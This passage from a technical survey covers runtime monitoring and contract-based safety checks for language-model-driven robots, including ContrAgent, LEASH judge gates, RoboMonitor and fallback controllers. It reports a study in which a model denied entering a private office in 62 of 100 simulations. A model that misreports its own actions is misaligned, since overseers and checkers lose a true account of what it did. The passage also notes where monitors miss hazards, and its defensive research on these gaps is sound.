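Under standard temporal logic semantics, this requires the robot to turn in the first step of any run in which it later observes an obstacle. The intended requirement was presumably that the robot turn after observing the obstacle, which is written □ (obstacle observed → ◇ (turn left or turn right)). A model checker tests the formula as written, so it would not catch a mismatch with the intended meaning.

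An engineer can remove much of this risk by basing the check on a source other than the planner. A symbolic run can take its effects from the skills' tested contracts, so "burner still on" stays in the table however the planner interprets the call. People can write general rules once and reuse them, as with SafeGate's templates. A different language model can look for hazards. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, two agents failed together less consistently when they ran on different models.

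Someone or something still has to interpret the request. Salfity and colleagues suggest that the agent could summarise its behaviour tree in plain language for the operator before the robot runs it, but they have not tried this. If the agent has misunderstood the request, its summary may also describe what it meant to do rather than what the tree does, so it would be better for a program to generate the summary from the tree.

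### When the description of the scene is wrong

A symbolic run starts from a list of facts about the room. SafeGate's benchmark supplied a written description of each scene, so its results measure how well the system judges scenes that have already been described. On a robot, that description has to come from cameras.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first in written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and became much less safe. For example, Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

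A plan check may not catch a hazard that the robot's model has misidentified. Suppose the model mistakes a knife on the counter for a spoon, and the plan is to pick up the spoon and give it to a child. SafeGate would find no sharp object in the list of facts, no template for blades would apply, and every state in the symbolic run would satisfy the contract.

In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. A checker that takes the robot's location from the model's account would then start its next run from a false state. The checker should instead get the position from the localization component, which has its own contract.

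Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 30% and 62% are not estimates of how often this would happen in a home. The figures are still evidence against treating a good score on written scenes, including SafeGate's, as a measure of how a robot will perform.

Engineers can handle some errors in the description by adding a margin to a required distance, as Damera and colleagues did for the warehouse robot. If a fact is missing, the program can run the plan once for each possibility. Five unknown yes-or-no facts require only 32 runs, and the plan passes if every run does. Neither method helps with the knife, because a distance margin cannot distinguish a knife from a spoon and the model did not list the object as unknown. A second detector that looks only for blades might help, if it does not make the same mistakes as the model.

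The description also goes out of date. During the soup plan's five-minute wait, a resident can put a glass in the arm's path or move the pot to another burner. The symbolic run was correct for the kitchen as it was when the plan began. SafeGate therefore rechecks the guards just before each action and halts the robot if one has become false. Halting is simple enough before the grasp but harder once the gripper is holding a pot of hot soup.

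## Detecting a broken contract while the robot is running

A runtime monitor is a program that checks assumptions and guarantees while the robot is acting, so it can catch problems that arise after the plan check. But it can use data only from the part of the run that has already happened, while a contract is a condition on the whole run.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A grasp skill guarantees that the pot will always tilt less than 10° and will be in the gripper within 10 seconds. Four seconds into the grasp, the pot is still level on the stove, so it is too early to decide whether either guarantee holds. If the pot tilts by 12° at second 5, the run has violated the tilt guarantee, whatever happens afterwards. If the pot is in the gripper at second 6, the run has permanently satisfied the other guarantee.

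*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) combines such verdicts into one value for a whole contract. Its system, ContrAgent, supervises language-model agents that act through software tools, but its definitions also suit a robot's contracts.

| Value | When it applies | Example for the grasp skill |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL | the run has violated the guarantee for good, but not the assumption | the pot tilts by 12° although the handle estimate has been accurate |
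| IDLE | the run has violated the assumption for good | the handle estimate is off by 3 cm |
| ACTIVE | the run has done neither | the arm is still reaching for the handle |

IDLE means only that the contract no longer requires anything, and the pot may be lying on the floor. ACTIVE does not mean success either, since a duty may still be outstanding.

After each event, ContrAgent reduces the formula to the part that the run still has to meet. Because it doesn't reread earlier events, the work per event doesn't grow with the length of the run. The same method works for duties with time limits. If a burner may stay on for at most 600 seconds and someone lights it at second 20, the remaining formula is "burner off by second 620", plus the same 600-second limit for any later lighting. When the formula reduces to "false", the run has violated it. The method never reports a violation that hasn't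 happened, but it sometimes reports one later than it could in theory be detected.

### A margin instead of a yes or no

The pot can be at 9.9° without any change in the verdict. Signal temporal logic therefore also has a robustness value, a signed margin that is positive when a condition holds and negative when it fails. The rules are short:

- the margin of "x is at most c" is c − x
- the margin of "always" is the smallest margin at any step so far
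- the margin of "eventually" is the largest margin at any step so far
- the margin of "p and q" is the smaller of the two, and "not" reverses the sign

In this invented run of the grasp skill, the camera module requires the arm to move no faster than 0.5 m/s, the pot may tilt by at most 10°, and the pot must be at least 5 cm above the stove within 10 seconds. Margins are in brackets.

| Time | Arm speed | Pot tilt | Pot height |
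|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.30 m/s (0.20) | 0° (10) | 0 cm (−5) |
| 1 s | 0.42 m/s (0.08) | 1° (9) | 0 cm (−5) |
| 2 s | 0.48 m/s (0.02) | 4° (6) | 1 cm (−4) |
| 3 s | 0.35 m/s (0.15) | 8° (2) | 4 cm (−1) |
| 4 s | 0.20 m/s (0.30) | 6° (4) | 7 cm (2) |
| Result | always: 0.02 m/s | always: 2° | eventually: 2 cm |

All three results are positive, so the run has met every condition so far. As the run continues, the smallest margin can only fall and the largest can only rise. The 2° result could still become negative if the pot tilts further, but the 2 cm result will stay positive. A negative margin on an "always" condition means it has failed for good, whereas an "eventually" condition with a negative margin can still be met before its deadline.

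An engineer can compare margins in different units by dividing each by its limit. The speed margin is then 4% of its limit and the tilt margin 20%, so the arm came closest to a violation at second 2, when its speed neared the limit. The monitor could have slowed the arm then, without waiting for a violation.

Damera and colleagues, who score their warehouse robot this way, found that the margin cannot fully replace the verdict. When the signal is exactly 0.5, "at most 0.5" is true and its negation is false, but both have a margin of zero, so their program computes the verdict separately. The program also reads the signals only at control steps, which are 0.05 seconds apart on average. In Fan and colleagues' tabletop tests, a typical excess of force was over within that time, so a monitor could miss it. One solution is to record the peak value since the last step. C-BASE similarly monitors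 the largest turning rate over the two seconds before a stop.

### Earlier warnings and deadlines

A skill's assumption often fails before its guarantee does, and by the time the guarantee fails, the damage is usually already happening. Suppose the error in the handle estimate jumps to 2.5 cm at second 3.0, and the gripper hits the rim and tilts the pot by 14° at second 4.1. A monitor that checks only the tilt raises the alarm while the soup is spilling. If it also checks the estimate, it has 1.1 seconds to stop the arm before it hits the pot.

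*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes monitoring as detecting deviations early rather than judging success afterwards. It lists missed preconditions among the risks that build up unnoticed. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes an assumption monitor that recognises unusual interactions with the environment, which shows when an earlier proof about the robot no longer applies. For a learned skill, the same monitor would show when the results of earlier trials no longer apply.

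But some of these alarms are unnecessary. An estimate that is 1.2 cm off breaks the grasp skill's assumption, but the skill may still lift the pot. The robot should therefore respond mildly to a broken assumption, such as by slowing down and taking another picture.

A contract that requires the burner to be off eventually, with no deadline, stays ACTIVE however long the burner is on. ContrAgent avoids this because a software session ends. It then reminds the agent of every open duty and marks any that remain unmet as FAIL. A household robot has no such session end. A 600-second limit produces a verdict, but only after the burner has been on too long. The monitor should therefore sound an alarm at 570 seconds, when the planner has to start moving the pot.

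### Assigning blame

When a pot falls, an engineer needs to know which component to repair. The rule for whole runs excuses too many failures to show this. ContrAgent's final value has the same weakness, because a session ends as IDLE if the assumption failed at any point, even after the guarantee had failed. C-BASE instead checks whether the component's assumption held up to and including the step where its guarantee failed.

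Take the run with the bad estimate again, and let the arm also move too fast after the estimate goes wrong.

| Time | Event | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | the handle estimate is 2.5 cm off | The camera module's guarantee fails. The arm has stayed below 0.5 m/s so far, so the failure counts against the camera module. |
| 3.4 s | the arm reaches 0.6 m/s | The camera module's assumption fails, too late to excuse it. |
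| 4.1 s | the pot tilts by 14° | The grasp skill's guarantee fails. Its assumption failed at 3.0 s, so this doesn't count against the skill. |

Under the rule for whole runs, both components would have kept their contracts. If the arm had sped up at 2.8 seconds instead, the camera module would not be at fault, and the fault would lie with whichever component had to respect the speed limit. In C-BASE this is the newly written component, whose contract contains its neighbours' limits. In the soup robot's table no component guarantees the arm's speed, so the contracts themselves would need repair.

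Damera and colleagues evaluated 600 random synthetic traces in two ways, reading each run as a whole and reading it step by step, and the verdicts differed on 44. In all 44, a neighbour failed first and the new component broke that neighbour's assumption only afterwards. Only the whole-run reading puts the blame on the new component.

Two cases need extra rules. If an assumption and a guarantee fail in the same step, C-BASE records a separate verdict, "same-tick", instead of choosing between them. A missed deadline has no single moment of failure, so when the robot fails to dock in time, the program checks the possible owners in a fixed order. It blames the environment if the environment's assumption failed, then checks the drive, then localization, and blames the controller only if none of these failed. The order is a convention, and a different one would assign some failures to a different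 team.

### From contracts to monitors on robot software

Cardoso and colleagues proposed in 2020 that contracts on robot software could be turned into monitors, and several of the same researchers have since built a tool for this, called Vanda. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes it. Vanda works with ROS, where programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics.

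An engineer writes a contract for each node in a small language. It lists the node's inputs and outputs, the topics that carry them, and the assumptions and guarantees as logical formulas. Vanda then works in three steps:

1. It parses the file and rejects contracts that are not well formed.
2. It extracts the node's name, its topics and its guarantees.
3. It translates the guarantees into a language for monitors, and writes a configuration file that tells an existing tool, ROSMonitoring, which topics to listen to.

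ROSMonitoring produces a monitor that runs as a separate node. The monitor intercepts messages on the relevant topics, checks their sequence against the guarantees, and publishes a message when a guarantee is broken. Luckcuck and colleagues applied this to a simulated rover that visits 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. One requirement is that the rover abandon its mission and return to the entrance if the radiation at a waypoint is too high.

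Vanda's monitors don't check assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that a node's assumption usually follows from the guarantee of the node that feeds it, which has its own monitor, so a second check would only take extra time. This is true of assumptions about other nodes but not of assumptions about conditions outside the software. If the kitchen is too dark for the camera module, the camera module's guarantee is the first to fail, and the monitor will report that module as faulty. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest monitoring assumptions about outside conditions. These conditions are the most likely to fail for a robot with learned parts.

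A monitor on messages also checks only what the nodes publish. The localization node publishes its estimate of the robot's position, so a monitor of that topic will accept an estimate that satisfies the contract even if the robot is somewhere else.

### Reading predicates from sensors

The arm's speed comes from joint sensors and is nearly exact. "Pot in the gripper" has to come from camera images and touch, and the program that reads it makes mistakes. These add up quickly. Suppose a soup task contains 40 checks, each of which raises a false alarm 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a faultless task is

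1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

False alarms would interrupt more than half of the good runs. To keep that to 5%, the false-alarm rate per check could be no more than about 0.13%. Requiring two alarms in a row would be enough if the errors were independent, but a reflection that causes one camera error will probably cause another a fifth of a second later. Waiting for a second alarm would also delay every true alarm.

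General-purpose detectors have false-alarm rates far above 0.13%. The best one that Li and colleagues cite has a balanced accuracy of 0.77. If its errors were split evenly between missed failures and false alarms, it would flag 23% of successful skills, and at least one skill in 93% of faultless ten-skill tasks. The success condition can also be wrong. Li and colleagues report an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition that was absent from the instruction or contradicted it.

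Touch sensing alone cannot detect every broken contract. *ConditionNET* (2025) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a bottle of apple juice but picks up orange juice instead. The gripper is closed and the force sensor registers a weight, so both readings indicate success. ConditionNET is a network that takes an image and a description of the action, and predicts whether the image satisfies the action's precondition, its effect or neither.

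In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 25 hours of unlabelled recordings from 12 tasks, because recordings of robots at work are plentiful but labelled failures are scarce. The network learned to predict what the cameras would show next given the robot's commands, to infer the commands from the change between images, and to fill in hidden parts of an image. They then trained it on 52 or 100 labelled episodes to give three outputs: the current phase of the task, the probability of failure and the probability that the task is complete. While the robot runs, the monitor uses only the instruction and the camera images, and has no connection to the controller it is judging.

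| | Packing reels, real robot | Sorting tools, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures detected | 15 of 18 | 11 of 12 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
| Recoveries started without a failure | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 35 | 39 |

Zero false triggers in 80 trials puts the true rate below about 3.7% per trial at 95% confidence, far better than 55%. The rate per check is lower still, because each trial contains many checks. The missed failures matter more. On the real robot, three undetected failures and two unsuccessful recoveries account for the five runs that did not complete the task. The monitor had also trained on these two tasks. On a harder set of recordings, which mixed good and failed runs at varying speeds, its average precision in detecting failures was 46% with 52 labelled episodes, below a rival's 59%, and 72% with 100, above the rival's. An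 average precision of 100% means that every failing moment ranks above every good one.

RoboMonitor reports that something has failed, but not which condition. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors with explicit logical specifications from those, like RoboMonitor, that define errors only implicitly. Agia's monitors are also implicit. They detect when a learned policy behaves inconsistently from one moment to the next or stops making progress, and they need no examples of failure. Such a monitor can stop an arm, but it cannot identify which component's contract broke.

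*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to produce explicit conditions without an engineer. Before each step of a task, GPT-4o looks at the scene and lists the conditions that must hold during the step and at its end. When the robot moves a pan of bread to the stove, for example, the pan must stay level, the bread must stay in it, and the pan must end up above the stove. A second network finds the relevant parts of the objects and reduces them to a few points. GPT-4o then writes a short program that calculates distances and angles from those points, such as one that checks that the pan tilts by no more than 15°. A tracker follows the points while the robot moves, so the program can run continuously without calling GPT-4o again.

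If a condition fails, the skill stops immediately and the program's explanation goes back to the planner. Zhou and colleagues report that, under severe disturbances, the success rate was 28.7% higher than that of earlier methods and the execution time was 31.8% shorter. The conditions during a step correspond to "always" guarantees and the conditions at its end correspond to effects, so the method produces something close to a contract. A person could read it, but nobody checks it before use.

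A third approach is to require separate evidence that a skill succeeded. Many robot systems treat a skill as finished when its controller returns "done", but in *RegenHarness* "done" means only that the controller has stopped. The system keeps one list of recent observations and another of accepted facts, and it adds a fact such as "pot in the gripper" to the second list only after a separate check of the evidence. The checker receives images from before and after the skill, but not the planner's statement that the grasp worked. This adds the independent check missing from skills such as PACTS, which predict their own success.

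The check can also return "ambiguous" when the evidence is inconclusive, or "stale" when it is too old. ContrAgent does not need these values because it checks tool calls, which are text that a program can read exactly. A robot needs them because, for example, its arm can block the camera's view of the pot. RegenHarness never counts missing evidence as success, and it often responds by looking again. Some facts also depend on more than the latest image. A robot that has to walk a circuit and return starts at its goal, so only a record of its route can show that it has finished. The evidence for RegenHarness so far is two demonstrations with a four-legged robot, one of them such a circuit, without failure rates.

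### Written contracts and a model as judge

An engineer could ask a model whether each action looks safe instead of using formulas. Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and health care, each with a written procedure. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
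|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The judging model blocked as many forbidden tasks as the contracts did, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. With a weaker agent, the procedure in the prompt stopped only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%, because its verdict does not depend on the agent's model. In a test on 571 recorded agent sessions, the unsafe sessions that ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of what the agent's actions meant, which no condition on tool calls could express.

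Meaning matters more in a kitchen. An arm can follow a collision-free path and lower a phone into a bowl of water. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built a judge for such cases. It uses a small, fast model that takes the current camera images and a question and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The planner and the judge share a written policy of 13 rules, and the judge acts at three points:

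- The task gate reviews the instruction before planning. It is the only gate that can end a task.
- The action gate reviews each action the planner proposes. If it refuses, the planner has to propose another.
- The commit gate pauses a skill just before the gripper opens or a liquid pours, and reviews that moment again.

A release that was safe when the skill began may no longer be safe when the arm arrives, so the commit gate acts like a precondition that a monitor checks again just before release.

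Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on RoboRisk, their set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Some instructions are harmful in themselves. Others are safe at first but become dangerous during the task, for example because a cat jumps into the basket that the robot is about to drop a dumbbell into. A run counts as harmful if the robot causes damage or does something that probably would, such as carrying a drink over a laptop. Each figure for the simulated tasks comes from 276 runs.

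| Planner | Harmful runs | Harmful with LEASH | Safe successes | Safe successes with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

On a physical arm, four planners caused harm in a combined 12 of 52 runs without LEASH and in none of 52 with it. A fifth planner, Grok 4.7, still caused harm in 5 of 13 runs with LEASH. The gates added 1.7% to the average run time.

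The judge cannot be credited with all of the improvement, because the planners in the comparison runs did not receive the 13 rules, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules without the gates. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful instructions, and the stronger planners, with the rules in their prompt, refused the rest. The two later gates were 98% to 100% accurate, but this was measured only on actions they approved. Actions they refuse never run, so nobody knows how many refusals were false alarms. When a hazard appeared during the task, LEASH made no difference for Gemini 4 Argon, which had 8 harmful runs of 45 without it and 9 with it.

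The judge also leaves long skills unsupervised between its gates, so a pot that tilts halfway to the table goes unnoticed. A tilt limit with a robustness margin covers that gap with almost no computation. The judge can catch the cat, however, while a contract probably can't, since no engineer is likely to have written a predicate for it. Speeds, forces, angles and deadlines belong in written contracts, where a program can check them many times a second. A judge is better kept for the few irreversible moments where the danger depends on what the objects are.

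### What the robot does next

When ContrAgent blocks a tool call, the call has not run and nothing has changed. A robot that stops in the middle of a skill is still holding a pot of hot soup, perhaps over someone's arm. A skill's contract therefore needs a guarantee about interruption as well as one about success. For the skills that carry the pot, it could be

□ (stop requested → ◇[0,2 s] (arm still and pot tilt ≤ 10° and gripper closed))

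together with a statement of how long the arm can hold this position, say 60 seconds. Without it, the monitor's alarm may be more dangerous than the fault that set it off.

The simplest response is to halt permanently, as SafeGate does. If the pot is in the air, halting only starts the 60 seconds, and someone has to arrive before they run out.

A fallback controller is a simple program, separate from the learned skill, that engineers can prove correct. Its only job is to bring the robot to a safe state, for instance by lowering the pot onto the nearest clear surface. The monitor has to switch to it while it can still succeed. If the arm is carrying the pot at 0.3 m/s towards the edge of the table and can brake at 1 m/s² without spilling, it needs 4.5 cm to stop. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, as RoboMonitor does, the arm travels another 6 cm first, so the switch has to come at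 least 10.5 cm before the edge. A slower monitor would have to switch earlier, which makes the safe region smaller. Luckcuck and colleagues mention two robot programming systems, SOTER and Drona, that include runtime safety mechanisms. The fallback also has a contract, and its assumptions may fail at the same time as the skill's. For example, a fallback that assumes a firm grip can't be relied on when the grip is slipping.

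Replanning lets the robot continue its task. RoboMonitor's recoveries, which engineers had defined in advance, succeeded in 24 of 26 attempts. LEASH lets the planner choose the recovery and instructs it not to resubmit a refused action unchanged. The interruption guarantee has to hold while the robot replans, and replanning relies on the component that may have caused the problem. Replanning can also go on indefinitely, so RegenHarness sets a budget for retries, new camera views and changes of skill. When the budget runs out, the robot stops safely or calls a person.

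A person can answer questions the robot cannot, such as whose glass is in the way and whether it may be moved. But a resident may be asleep or out, and a quick "go ahead" may tell the robot nothing new. In the RoboRisk tests, planners that asked for help always got the same reply, which gave permission but no new information, so the results don't show how much a well-informed answer would have helped. LEASH's policy does not let the user's approval override a hard safety rule. The robot should put the pot down before it waits for an answer, so the fallback controller is useful even when a person makes the decision.

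The old skill must stop controlling the arm before anything else takes over. RegenHarness requires confirmation that the robot has stopped or is holding still, but its current software accepts the return of the cancel command as that confirmation. If the robot keeps moving briefly after the command returns, this repeats the mistake of trusting "done", and two controllers could end up driving the arm while it holds the soup.

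Trials must also test the interruption guarantee, but ordinary trials don't, because they run each skill to its end. Engineers would have to stop the skill at random moments and count the spills.
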